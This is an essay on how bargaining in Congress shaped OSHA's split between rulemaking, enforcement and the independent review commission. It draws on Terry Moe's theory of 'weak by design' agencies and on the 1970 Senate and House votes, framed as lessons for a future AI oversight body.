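# Agencies weakened by compromise: OSHA's split design and what it suggests for AI oversight

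## What a regulatory agency does and who decides its structure

A regulatory agency is a government body that sets and enforces rules for private conduct in a field such as broadcasting, the sale of securities or workplace safety. In the United States, Congress creates most such agencies by statute. The statute names the agency's task and settles who leads the agency, what powers and procedures it has, and who may review its decisions. Political scientists call these decisions about the agency's design "structural choice."

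Legislators want different things from an agency's structure. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) surveys how economists and political scientists explain bureaucracy and finds many possible aims. Legislators may want to serve the general public interest, but they may also want credit with voters, protection from blame, benefits for campaign contributors, or insurance against a later Congress changing the policy. The best structure depends on which of these aims they have, so an agency that looks badly designed to an outsider may suit the legislators who voted for it.

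The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, writes safety and health rules for most private workplaces and inspects those workplaces. A citation is OSHA's formal notice that an employer has broken a rule. If the employer disputes it, a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), judges the dispute. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave both bodies their roles.

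### Making rules, enforcing them and judging disputes

A dispute over respirators at a steel company, described in the Supreme Court's 1991 opinion in Martin v. OSHRC (reproduced on FindLaw), shows what a regulatory agency does. Coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for blast furnaces, give off carcinogenic emissions. The Secretary of Labor, who heads the department that includes OSHA, issued rules that limited these emissions and required employers to provide respirators in certain circumstances. Lawyers call this function rulemaking.

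The next function is enforcement, which covers inspecting and prosecuting. For example, a compliance officer investigated the CF&I Steel Corporation and found that it had given 28 employees respirators that failed a test for a tight seal. Some of those employees were exposed to emissions above the legal limit. The officer issued a citation and assessed a $10,000 penalty.

CF&I contested the citation, and somebody then had to decide who was right. This is adjudication, the last of the three functions. An administrative law judge, who hears cases for an agency rather than for an ordinary court, sided with the government. The review commission took up the case and threw the citation out in 1986. The commissioners did not conclude that the masks fitted. They concluded that the officer had relied on the wrong paragraph: the one he cited required the company to train workers in using respirators,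 while a different one required a proper fit. (The officer himself had conceded that he might have picked the wrong standard.)

An agency needs all three functions to change conditions in a factory. The coke oven rule would have done little for those 28 people without an inspector to test their masks, and the inspection did little while the citation remained cancelled. Someone can therefore weaken an agency by weakening just one of its functions.

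### One agency or two

Congress usually gives rulemaking, enforcement and adjudication to a single agency. In the CF&I case, the Supreme Court's examples were the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The FTC alone administers some 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, judges cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, as the justices noted in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

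Mintz's *Separation of Functions* gives four good practical reasons for combining regulatory functions in a single agency: it concentrates expertise, makes clear who is accountable, works more efficiently and can coordinate its policy. If the people who wrote a rule also oversee the people who apply it, the head of the agency can settle a disagreement about what the rule means.

Critics have long objected that the same agency acts as prosecutor and judge. Congress usually responds by separating the two roles within the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must proceed, ordinarily requires an agency to keep the staff who prosecute a case apart from the staff who judge it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, pointed out in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication*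 (1986) that both groups still report ultimately to the head of the agency, who is responsible for all three functions. ACUS thought that internal separation had on the whole worked satisfactorily, but admitted that it had never silenced the critics.

OSHA's arrangement, which lawyers call split enforcement, goes further. OSHA makes and enforces the rules, and the independent Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission judges disputed cases. In *The Split-Enforcement Model*, Johnson described this design as relatively novel and seldom used at the time Congress adopted it for workplace safety. On its website, the commission explains the split as a way to give employers, workers and OSHA an impartial hearing.

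ACUS studied split enforcement in workplace and mine safety and could not tell whether it produced fairer decisions than the usual arrangement, partly because fairness is hard to measure. It declined to say which was better. It did find a drawback in the split, because Congress had not made clear whether OSHA or the commission had final authority on questions of law and policy, and the two had fallen into conflicts that ACUS considered unnecessary. The CF&I case was a conflict of this kind, since the Secretary and the commission read the same rule differently and each could give reasons.

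Someone who cared only about fair trials might also ask for a review commission, so its existence does not by itself prove that anybody wanted a weak regulator. The case that OSHA was weak by design has to rest on who asked for the commission, what they hoped it would do and what it did in practice.

### Cabinet agencies and independent commissions

How firmly the president controls an agency is a separate question from how many functions it has. OSHA is part of a cabinet department, and the assistant secretary who runs it answers to the Secretary of Labor, who answers to the president. *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, explains that the president can usually dismiss such appointees at any time without giving a reason, unless a statute provides otherwise. A cabinet agency therefore tends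 to change direction when the president does.

An independent commission is led by several members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Members usually serve fixed terms, and many commissions reserve some seats for the party out of power. Congress gave members of many commissions "for cause" protection, which means the president may dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, not over a policy disagreement. By one count, 33 executive branch boards and commissions have at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed presidential appointee. The founding statutes of 16 of them include this protection, among them that of OSHRC, whose members serve six-year terms. One argument for the protection is that experts make better decisions when politicians cannot fire them for those decisions.

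The line between independent and executive agencies is blurry. In *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, Datla and Revesz surveyed federal agencies for features associated with independence, including protection from removal, a multi-member board, partisan balance, and freedom to deal with Congress directly over budgets and other business. Legislators can grant, refuse or trade each of these features separately.

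Agency leaders' legal protection from being fired has recently become much weaker. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power, that the president must be able to remove at will any officer who exercises such power, and that the 1935 precedent protecting FTC commissioners no longer stood. On the same day the Court upheld similar protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history.

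The ruling's effect on OSHRC is unclear. The justices expressly left open the status of specialized tribunals outside the ordinary judiciary, and a commission that only judges cases looks more like a tribunal than the FTC does. But the majority counted in-house adjudication among the FTC's executive powers. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the removal protections at dozens of other commissions as being on "precarious legal footing".

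They also listed ways Congress can still limit a president's hold over a commission. It can set a quorum, a minimum number of members without whom the commission cannot act, which lets the Senate paralyze the commission by refusing to confirm anybody. It can also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. The analysts warned that such rules might leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. For anybody designing a new regulator, the most important consequence of the ruling seems to me to be that the safest remaining guards against presidential control can also stop the agency from acting.

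### Where a bill can be stopped

A bill to create an agency has to get past several groups, any of which can stop it. Each chamber of Congress first refers the bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, as the chart in the Congressional Research Service's *From Bill to Law* shows. A committee that dislikes the bill can stop it by not acting on it.

In the House of Representatives a bill that reaches the floor needs an ordinary majority. The Senate is harder. Its members can prolong debate to prevent a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster, and under current rules most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to advance. One party rarely has that many. When Phillips (2026), in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*, explained the rule in July, the Republican majority held 53 seats, seven short. (Until 1975 the bar was two-thirds of the senators voting, so it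 stood higher still when Congress debated OSHA.)

The two chambers must then agree on identical text. They can send amendments back and forth or appoint members to a conference committee that works out a compromise. This gives the side that lost in one chamber another chance in the other. Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* concludes that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process.

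Suppose that 55 senators want a strong safety agency and the president would prefer none. The 55 are a majority, but they need five more votes to end debate, and then either the president's signature or, if every senator takes part, 67 votes to override a veto. Political scientists use the term "pivot" for an actor whose consent a bill needs to pass. Here the sixtieth senator is a pivot, and so is the president unless the supporters have 67 votes. In return for consent, either can demand a change in the agency's structure, such as a narrower power to inspect or a separate body to hear appeals.

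A bill to create an agency can be weakened and still fail. Supporters of a federal consumer agency spent most of the 1970s trying to get one. It would have argued the consumer's side before other agencies and the courts, without regulating any industry itself. The House passed a weakened version in 1971 and the White House reluctantly endorsed it, but a Senate filibuster stopped the bill the following autumn. This account of the bill comes from *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills* (1972) by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who blamed the White House for directing the filibuster and was not a neutral observer.

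The supporters came back in 1975 with more concessions. According to a press clipping in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the new bill dropped grants to encourage consumer activism in states and localities and added safeguards for small businesses. A Senate committee approved it 12 to 1, as the White House aide William Kendall reported in *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*. The full Senate passed it that May with an exemption for the intelligence agencies (CIA, 1975).

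In 1978 the House voted the proposal down, 227 to 189. By then one chamber or the other had passed a version five times in seven years, and President Carter and the Speaker of the House both backed it, according to a Washington Post article from that year reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2022). The article plainly favored the bill, but its vote counts illustrate the difficulty. Supporters repeatedly won a majority in one chamber, but they needed enough votes in both, and a willing president, within the same two-year Congress, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

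The same obstacles make an agency's structure hard to change once it is law. Justice Gorsuch said in the FTC case that if Congress now wanted to take power back from the commissions, it might need a veto-proof majority, because a president would probably refuse to give that power up. Supporters who accept a bad structure to get a bill through, planning to fix it later, have to get past the committee, the filibuster and the veto again.

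People who want an agency to carry out its mandate effectively (its supporters) usually have to bargain with people who do not (its opponents), and the agency's structure is one of the things they can bargain over. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that opponents use this position to get agencies that work badly. An agency can also fail because of a small budget, a hostile president or a problem that even a well-designed agency could not solve. Whether an agency performs badly because it was built that way matters for proposals to oversee artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, because a statute creating a US oversight body would also have to get through congressional committees, the Senate and the president.

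## Terry Moe's argument: why opponents help to design agencies

In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", a chapter in Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?* (1989), Moe argued that the fight over a policy also produces the organization that carries it out. The people who win and lose that fight, he thought, rarely have efficiency in mind. He was writing against an old idea in public administration that politics and administration are separate jobs, with elected officials choosing the policy and administrators carrying it out as efficiently as they can. On that view, a badly organized agency is a mistake that better managers could correct.

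Moe wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." The quotation is from *Moe* on Wikisum, an archive of unsigned notes by graduate students that warns readers not to rely on them. But *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) quotes some of the same passages in the same words.

### What a group would build if it never had to worry

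Moe argues that an explanation of an agency's structure should start with what interest groups such as unions, trade associations and environmental organizations wanted, and only then turn to the politicians. These groups will deal with the agency for decades, so they care a great deal about details that few voters care about, such as how it hears appeals.

Even a group with complete power and no fear of losing it would have trouble controlling its agency, because the officials who run the agency know more than the group does and work mostly out of its sight. The group could write a rule for every situation, but then the officials could not use what they know. Moe argues that the group would instead look for officials whose behavior it can predict, usually trained professionals, and give them reasonable freedom.

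A group would choose that design if it considered only technical grounds. Moe gives two reasons why groups in a democracy do not get it, and each affects the design in a different way.

### Supporters who tie their own agency's hands

Moe calls the first cause political uncertainty. The owner of a company keeps it until she sells it, but a group that wins in politics "does not own what it creates", as Moe put it in a 1991 article that de Figueiredo quotes. Whoever holds office next takes over the agency and may turn it against its founders.

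So the supporters protect the agency from the politicians who will later control it. According to Wikisum, Moe lists several ways to do this. Supporters can write a detailed statute that leaves the agency few choices. They can staff it with professionals, who tend to resist political interference, and keep the number of political appointees small. They can oppose formal oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of the government, and have it make decisions through court-like procedures that politicians cannot easily disrupt.

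These protections also make an agency less efficient. For example, a statute might order a clean water agency to issue rules on fifty named chemicals within two years. A hostile administrator cannot quietly drop the subject, because supporters can sue. But a friendly administrator who learns that five of the chemicals do nearly all the damage still has to spend staff time on the other forty-five. Supporters knowingly accept this inefficiency so that the agency will survive an election.

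### What opponents ask for

The second cause is political compromise, in which opponents with a pivot on their side get parts of the design in return for consent. Moe begins with the general point that opponents want structures that work against effective performance. The particular demands on his list are these:

- Openings for politicians to intervene. A legislator who can reach into the agency can call off an investigation of a local employer.
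- Appointment and personnel rules that let politicians direct the agency. If the agency's leaders change with each administration, the opponents need to win only one election to get leaders they like.
- Procedures that let the opponents take part, present evidence, appeal and delay. A company that must fix a hazard only after its last appeal saves money for as long as the appeal runs, even if it loses.
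- "Objective" assessments of what the agency's decisions will do. This one is hard to argue against in public. But the agency has to pay for each study out of its own staff time, and the study gives the other side something to attack in court. The cost of a new ventilation system is also much easier to count than the illnesses it prevents.

Both sides may ask for court-like procedures, supporters because judges are harder to pressure than administrators, and opponents because hearings take time. Readers therefore cannot tell from a statute's text which side wanted a hearing requirement. But supporters who fear the next election have no reason to ask for more political appointees or easier intervention by Congress, so provisions for either are probably concessions to opponents.

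Moe's argument requires only that opponents prefer an agency that is less effective against them and can trade their votes for concessions. He goes further and writes that opponents are "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy", but an employer may only want fewer fines, or a hearing before somebody who doesn't work for the inspector, and not care how the agency treats everybody else.

### Legislators and presidents

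Moe gives three reasons why legislators mostly don't resist a bad agency design, even though they will have to oversee the result. The winning group presses them not to interfere with its agency. If they did have control, both sides would pester them about every later dispute. And serious oversight is slow, difficult work that benefits a legislator less than other uses of the same time. Legislators instead value "particularized control", the power to step in on a specific matter, for instance when a constituent complains.

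A legislator who trades away an agency's effectiveness therefore gives up little that matters to him personally. In a passage of his chapter that de Figueiredo quotes, Moe writes that Congress builds what the groups ask for "piece by piece—however grotesque the pieces, however inconsistent with one another".

A single interest group has less hold on presidents than on members of Congress, because the public holds presidents responsible for the whole government and they care about their place in history. In Moe's account, presidents want a coherent bureaucracy that they can direct from the center, which is close to the textbook picture of good organization. But presidents get agencies that Congress has already designed, often to keep politicians out. They respond by adding a layer of their own, such as a requirement that agencies clear their rules with the White House. The extra layer may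 suit the president but still leave the agency with one more step to get through.

Moe and Wilson (1994), in *Presidents and the Politics of Structure*, extended this part of the theory by analyzing the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right. The president, whose approval a bill usually needs, often wants something different from what an industry wants. The president may want the new agency inside a cabinet department, under an official he can fire, while the industry wants a right to appeal the agency's decisions. A bill that has to satisfy both can create an agency that is under political control and has slow procedures.

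### A bargain in numbers

The logic of compromise is easier to follow with numbers. These are illustrative and do not measure any real agency.

Suppose an agency's effectiveness is scored from 0 (it achieves nothing) to 10, and its supporters want 10. They need the consent of one pivotal legislator, say the sixtieth senator, who dislikes the agency and loses 1 point for each point of effectiveness. Blocking the popular bill would lose the senator 4 points with voters. The supporters make a single offer, which the senator accepts if accepting loses no more points than blocking. An agency with a score of 4 can therefore pass, but the senator would block one with a score of 5 even though a majority wants it.

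Now let the supporters add a sweeping mandate, such as a promise to protect every citizen from dangerous products. The pivot can claim credit for voting for it, and the credit is worth 1. If B is the cost of blocking and M the credit from the mandate, the pivot accepts whenever E − M is no larger than B. The best the supporters can get is

E = B + M,

up to the maximum of 10. With B = 4 and M = 1, that is 5. The statute promises safety for everybody and creates a body with half the strength it would need. Both sides had a reason to like the promise: it bought the supporters a unit of effectiveness, and it gave the pivot something to show the voters.

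Then a disaster happens, and the penalty for blocking rises from 4 to 9. With the mandate, E = 10 now passes. The senator dislikes the agency as much as before but accepts it because blocking it would now be worse.

The example assumes that the supporters write the offer. If the pivot wrote it and the supporters preferred any agency to none, the bill would have the same sweeping mandate and an E barely above zero. Real bargaining falls between these results, so the outcome depends partly on who drafts the bill and who can amend it late in the process.

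The example also shows why a weak design tends to last. Suppose the law passed at E = 4, and two years later the supporters propose an amendment to raise E to 8. That would leave the pivot worse off by another 4. Blocking a technical amendment that few voters have heard of might leave the pivot worse off by only 1, so the supporters can get to 5 at most. Moe held that the choices Congress makes when it first designs an agency usually last longer, and matter more, than later ones.

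In a 1994 article that de Figueiredo quotes at length, Moe and Caldwell argued that American statutes are protected because a bill to change one can die in many places. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can rewrite the statute, so it makes little sense to lock a policy into an agency's structure. The American system also protects strong agencies. Moe notes in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that supporters may need a large coalition to create an agency, but a smaller or different one is enough to block changes to it. An agency that got E = 10 after a disaster may keep its powers on paper long after the public has lost interest. Opponents will then look for ways around the statute, such as the agency's budget.

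### Why the price is a bad structure

One objection to Moe's argument is that an agency with a grand mandate and clumsy procedures wastes money, so both sides could do better. They might agree on a short list of duties and a competent agency to carry them out, or the supporters might buy off the opponents with a tax break. Economists who follow Ronald Coase argue that people who are free to bargain will find such deals, because otherwise they would miss out on gains.

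Moe replied in 2005 that political deals of this kind are usually too difficult to make. Someone has to work out who should be compensated, how much, and on what conditions. The parties also need some assurance that the deal will hold when power changes hands, but a sitting Congress cannot bind the next one. He concluded that many such bargains never happen.

This seems to me a good explanation of why a regulator's opponents ask for bad procedures. A small, competent agency is dangerous to them because a later Congress can give it more duties, and it will already be able to carry them out. An agency that has to hold a hearing before it does anything will be slow whatever its duties, so opponents may find it safer even if it costs everybody more.

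Opponents also have more reason to care about structure than a party to a business contract, who can refuse to sign if they expect to lose from it, whereas an employer cannot refuse to be inspected. In his 1990 article "Political Institutions", Moe had already complained that theorists studied institutions as ways for people to cooperate and neglected that they are also "weapons of coercion and redistribution" (quoted by Wikisum).

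Moe also disagreed on this point with the leading theories of agency design. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that a winning coalition uses an agency's structure to keep bureaucrats faithful to it. Murray Horn argued that legislators use structure to make their promises to groups last. Moe accepted much of both accounts but objected that they leave out the losing side.

In 2005, Moe argued that winners can impose the institutions they want on the losers without bargaining. This is compatible with his 1989 chapter, despite the apparent conflict, because opponents' influence depends on whether the bill needs their votes. Opponents whose votes aren't needed get nothing, and the supporters can design the agency as they please, subject to their own fears about the future. When the bill does need opponents' votes, they become part of the winning coalition for that bill, and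 the concessions they demand go into the statute.

### How uncertain is uncertain?

If politics always involves uncertainty and compromise, Moe's account implies that every agency should be badly designed, but some are clearly much better than others. De Figueiredo attributes this mismatch to Moe treating uncertainty and compromise as either present or absent, when both vary in strength. Insulating an agency also has drawbacks for its founders, and if these are large enough, the founders would rather risk losing control of it after the next election.

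He tested the uncertainty half of the theory with a game between two groups, A and B. In each period one group is randomly put in office, A with probability γ. The group in office runs its own program and decides whether to overturn the other's. If only one program stands, its owner gets 1 and the other group gets 0. If both stand, each group gets β, a number between 0 and 1. Each group values next period's payoffs at a fraction δ of current ones. If either group overturns the other's program, the other retaliates permanently.

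Group A can take 1 today by overturning B's program, and after that it will get 1 only in the periods when it holds office. It does better to leave B alone if

β ≥ 1 − δ + δγ.

If δ = 0.9 and A expects to win half the time, sharing must be worth at least 0.55 to A. If A expects to win nine times out of ten, sharing must be worth at least 0.91, because A has little to fear from retaliation. The truce is therefore easiest to keep when elections are close to a coin toss, whereas Moe and others had assumed that uncertainty makes groups more defensive.

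In a second version of the game, the groups can insulate their programs at a cost, and when one group nearly always wins, only the weaker group does so. De Figueiredo points out that Moe illustrated political uncertainty with environmentalists and consumer advocates, who had long been shut out and had every reason to protect their gains while they could. Moe did not ask whether big business would do the same in its turn. De Figueiredo counts OSHA as Moe's example of compromise, between two well-established groups. He also concedes that his disagreement with Moe depends partly on how uncertainty is defined. If it means a group's own chance of losing, his results support Moe's intuition.

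The criticism does less harm to the compromise half of the argument, because the bargaining example already allows for variation. The agency is weak if the pivot can easily block it and strong otherwise. Whether real agencies follow that pattern is a statistical question, discussed later.

### Three claims about where weakness comes from

People who say that an agency is "designed to fail" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

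One claim is that opponents intended the agency to fail. The best evidence would be what they told each other at the time, such as a trade association's letter to its members explaining what an amendment would do to inspections. Public testimony is weaker evidence, because a lobbyist who wanted the law to fail would be unlikely to tell a committee so. It would also help to know which alternatives the opponents turned down. If they rejected a faster procedure that was equally fair, fairness was probably not their main concern.

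An outcome alone proves very little about whether anyone intended it. The Regulatory Review illustrates this with a list of policy disappointments, including the return of farm subsidies after the Freedom to Farm Act had lifted restrictions on planting. For each one, one can tell "a plausible story" about somebody who wanted that result. Since the same is true of nearly any failure, a plausible story is only a reason to look for evidence of intent, such as letters.

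Another claim is that bargaining produced a weakness that nobody chose as a whole. Suppose three pivotal legislators each ask for one extra step before a company has to fix a hazard, and each step lets 70 percent of sound cases through. With all three steps, the agency would succeed in only about 34 percent of sound cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), although none of the legislators asked for an agency that fails that often. To support this claim, a historian would need successive drafts of the bill that show which provision was added to win whose vote, and some evidence that the trouble comes from the combination of provisions.

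"Weak by design" covers both of these cases. It means that an agency's structure predictably makes it less effective and that somebody sought that structure or accepted it to reach a deal, even if nobody wanted the agency to fail.

The remaining claim is that the weakness came later. An agency may start with a sound structure and then lose its budget, get a head who dislikes its work, or face hostile judges. If the agency did well for some years and then got worse under the same statute, the statute can't be the whole explanation.

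Weakness that appears years later can still come from the original bargain. *Administrative Sabotage*, a Michigan Law Review article about agencies that undermine their own programs, argues that the original statute affects whether such efforts succeed, through the choice of leadership, the way Congress spreads authority among agencies, and the breadth of the powers it grants. Moe lists openings for politicians to intervene among the things opponents ask for. If opponents bargained for a director whom the president can fire, and twelve years later a president fires the director and inspections stop, the bargain helped cause the weakness. To show this, one has to connect the provision the opponents won with the tool somebody later used.

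### Can anybody foresee what a structure will do?

Moe's theory depends on groups knowing roughly what a procedure will do before they bargain over it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. Gersen separates political uncertainty, about who will hold power, from policy uncertainty, about what a measure will do even if the agency carries it out faithfully. For example, Congress might require better restraints in cars and find that drivers who feel safer drive more aggressively. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, similarly describes political institutions as the product of strategic choices by people who are uncertain about the effects of those choices.

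The objection is weaker against opponents than against supporters. Supporters want a complicated organization to achieve something, and it can fail in many ways they did not foresee. Opponents mostly want ways to slow it down, and they don't need to predict an agency's future to expect that a right of appeal will help the people it cites. Uncertainty may even make such a right more attractive, because an industry that can't tell which rules are coming will prefer a general means of delay to an exemption from any particular rule.

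Interest groups also know more than most people involved in designing an agency. Their lawyers have dealt with earlier agencies and seen which procedures slowed those agencies down. According to Wikisum's notes on "The Politics of Structural Choice", Moe's 1990 restatement of the theory, he attributed the importance of groups to the problem of information and to the groups' reputations.

But the objection does limit what one can conclude from a particular flaw. Procedures sometimes backfire on the people who asked for them. If an industry wins a right to sue the agency in order to delay rules, and the statute words that right broadly, a union can also sue to make the agency issue a rule. And a feature that looks like sabotage thirty years later may have seemed harmless to everyone at the time. The word "predictably" in the definition of "weak by design" therefore has to refer to what people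 could have predicted when they made the deal, so the useful evidence is a warning from that time, from a supporter who complained about the provision or an official who said it would not work. If everybody expected a provision to help the agency and it hobbled the agency instead, that provision is not evidence that the agency was weak by design.

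## How OSHA's structure was bargained, 1968 to 1970

President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national workplace safety law in January 1968, saying that job accidents killed more than 14,000 Americans a year and injured 2.2 million. Congress never voted on his bill. In *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, Labor Department historian MacLaury attributes this to the other events of that year, including the Vietnam protests and Johnson's decision not to run again.

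President Richard Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970. Before then, most business lobbyists had accepted that some federal law was coming, and they argued mainly about who would set the standards employers must meet, inspect workplaces, judge employers' formal challenges to citations ("contests"), and research hazards.

### Why employers minded the Labor Department

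Two cabinet departments had a claim to the program before there was a bill. The Public Health Service, part of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), had studied industrial disease since 1914. The Labor Department enforced safety rules on federal contractors. Joint task forces of the two departments made no progress, and in the fall of 1967 the White House gave the problem to its Bureau of the Budget. The bureau chose the Labor Department, partly because the unions preferred it, according to *Liberalism at Work*, a political history of OSHA. Johnson's bill therefore had the Secretary of Labor write and enforce the standards, while HEW supplied the science.

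Kodak, Du Pont, General Electric and American Telephone & Telegraph took part in private talks organized by the medical director of the New York Times, and all four accepted the principle of federal regulation. But the business side would not accept a program inside the Labor Department, and the unions and the Johnson administration would not agree to put it elsewhere. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, opposed federal regulation altogether and accused the unions of trying to create a labor "czar" with life-and-death power over industry.

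Employers thought the Labor Department favored unions. They expected unions to use the threat of federal inspections to win concessions on other matters, and a steel industry lobbyist told Congress that unions often raised safety complaints just to build a case against an employer. The unions presumably liked the department for the same reason employers disliked it. Moe lists placement in a friendly part of the government among the things an agency's supporters ask for.

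### Nixon's board

Nixon had promised federal action on job safety during his campaign, and in August 1969 he sent Congress a proposal that avoided choosing between the Labor Department and HEW. A new five-person board would set and enforce the standards. Labor would only inspect, and HEW would do the research.

The Chamber of Commerce now changed sides and supported a federal law. MacLaury attributes this mainly to the board, and adds that the administration had listened to industry while drafting the bill. Organized labor opposed the bill completely. Its allies in Congress also objected that only willful, flagrant violators would pay penalties, so an employer could ignore a standard until an inspector arrived.

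Historians disagree about who would have judged contests under this plan. *Liberalism at Work* assigns them to the courts. MacLaury has the board enforcing its own standards, and Mintz's *Administrative Separation of Functions* (1998) also gives the board both the rulemaking and the judging. Mintz's reading, which cites the text of the Senate version, is better documented.

The administration then revised its plan twice to win over moderate Democrats. William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican in the House, put his name to one revision. Officials of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of unions, helped draft it because their chief lobbyist thought a stronger bill would lose on the House floor. John Sheehan, who lobbied for the Steelworkers, refused to support it, and the committee's Democrats kept their original bill. The other revision kept a board but gave workers more rights to take part in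 enforcement. Ralph Nader said he would accept moving the program out of the Labor Department in return for those rights. The Steelworkers rejected that bargain too.

People who wanted a strong safety law disagreed about whether a separate board would cripple it. Nader, a critic of industry, was willing to compromise on the board to get something he valued more.

The table sets out the main proposals and the law that Congress finally passed.

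| Proposal | Setting standards | Inspecting | Judging contests | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor-backed Democratic bills, 1968–70 | Secretary of Labor | Labor Department | Labor Department, which then had to go to court to enforce its orders | HEW |
| Nixon administration's bill, 1969 | Independent five-member board | Labor Department | The same board, according to Mintz; the courts, according to *Liberalism at Work* | HEW |
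| Business-backed substitutes, 1970 (Dominick in the Senate, Steiger in the House) | Independent board | Labor Department | Separate independent commission | Included in Steiger's version |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | Secretary of Labor, through OSHA | OSHA, or a state with an approved program | Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) | National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in HEW |

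### Senator Javits's amendment

The Senate took up the Democratic bill, S. 2193, after the elections of November 1970. On November 16 Peter Dominick, a Colorado Republican, tried to replace it with a version of the Nixon plan. Under his substitute, a board would have set standards and a commission would have decided contested cases. It failed by two votes.

Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, had introduced Nixon's bill in the Senate the year before. On November 17 he proposed to leave the Democratic bill's standard setting alone and change only how cases were judged. His amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (1970), created a commission of three presidential appointees who could be removed only for cause. Hearing examiners would try the cases. An examiner's decision would become final after thirty days unless a commissioner called it up for review, and the loser could then take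 the case to a federal court of appeals. Two members made a quorum, and the commission could act only if at least two agreed, so with one seat empty either remaining member could block a decision.

Mintz collects Javits's three main reasons for the commission, one of which was speed. Under the committee's bill, the Secretary of Labor would have had to ask a court to enforce each order, whereas the commission's orders would take effect unless a court of appeals suspended them. Javits thought this might save as much as 18 months. But the saving would have come from making the orders self-enforcing, which Congress could have done for the Secretary's own orders without creating a commission.

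Another reason was due process, the principle that the government must treat people fairly before penalizing them. A company that faced a penalty would want judges who had not investigated it. Javits distinguished judging from rulemaking. A standard applies to a whole industry, which has time to argue about it in hearings and in court, but a ruling in one case can put one rubber company at a disadvantage against the others. He said that as a lawyer he would be comfortable with the Secretary writing the standards but worried about the Secretary deciding the cases.

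His last reason was that the Secretary could not personally review large numbers of cases and would hand them to a panel of officials anyway, so Congress might as well make the panel independent.

The Senate labor committee had already answered the due-process argument in its report on the bill. The committee noted that the Administrative Procedure Act required the Labor Department to separate its prosecutors from its judges internally, as most other regulatory agencies did, and thought this satisfied due process. Javits conceded that the Act would apply with or without a commission, and that, on paper, the courts might restrain the Secretary more than they would the commission. But he told the Senate that what mattered was the climate, and that business felt an "infinitely greater assurance" with a commission than with the Secretary, although he said he did not understand why the bill worried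 business so deeply.

Javits said he had offered the amendment in committee as a compromise and had run into "hard and unyielding opposition" from organized labor, for reasons he did not understand. He said other senators had told him that if the committee had accepted it, the Senate would hardly be arguing about the bill.

The commission's independence brought in votes. Spessard Holland, a Florida Democrat, said he would support the amendment after Javits told him that the Labor Department would not control the new commission. Holland thought enforcement had to be independent. Harrison Williams of New Jersey, who was managing the bill for the Democrats, asked who could serve on the commission. He recalled that Congress had told the president to draw a similar body for metal mines from labor, industry and the professions. Javits replied that presidents usually chose advisory committees that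 way, but not commissions, and that the Senate could reject poor nominees.

The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the whole bill the same day by 83 votes to 3, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 599*. MacLaury writes that both the Senate Democrats and the Nixon administration supported the compromise, but *Liberalism at Work* lists the commission among four late compromises that the unions had to accept.

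### The House vote and the conference

A week later the House chose Steiger's substitute over the Democratic bill by 220 votes to 173, as Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 383* shows. The Chamber of Commerce had campaigned against the Democratic bill during the elections, and MacLaury thinks this lost the bill some support. The House version created two new bodies, a board to set standards and a commission to hear appeals.

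The two versions then went to a conference committee. Both chambers had already voted for an independent body to judge contests, but the conferees still had to decide who would write the standards. The chairmen of the House and Senate committees, both liberal Democrats, had picked the conferees, so the conference leaned toward labor. It accepted the Senate bill almost unchanged and dropped the standards board that the House had just approved.

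In return, the Senate side gave up an important power. Its bill would have let the Labor Department close all or part of a plant for up to 72 hours, without a court order, when workers were in imminent danger. William Saxbe of Ohio had tried to remove this power on the Senate floor. He argued that a judge should decide whether to put hundreds of people out of work, that 99 percent of employers would fix such a danger at once, and that an inspector who was solely responsible would be reluctant to act. The power stayed in the bill until the conference, where the House side got it removed. Since then the Secretary has had to seek an order from a federal district court.

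Nixon could still have vetoed the bill, and Republicans in the House planned to fight it. They gave up when Secretary of Labor James Hodgson announced that the president approved of it. The House accepted the conference text by 310 votes to 58 on December 17, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > House > Vote 419*. At least 137 of the 310 had either voted for Steiger's substitute in November or missed that vote. Most of the House was willing to accept a safety law without a standards board when the alternative was voting against a safety law.

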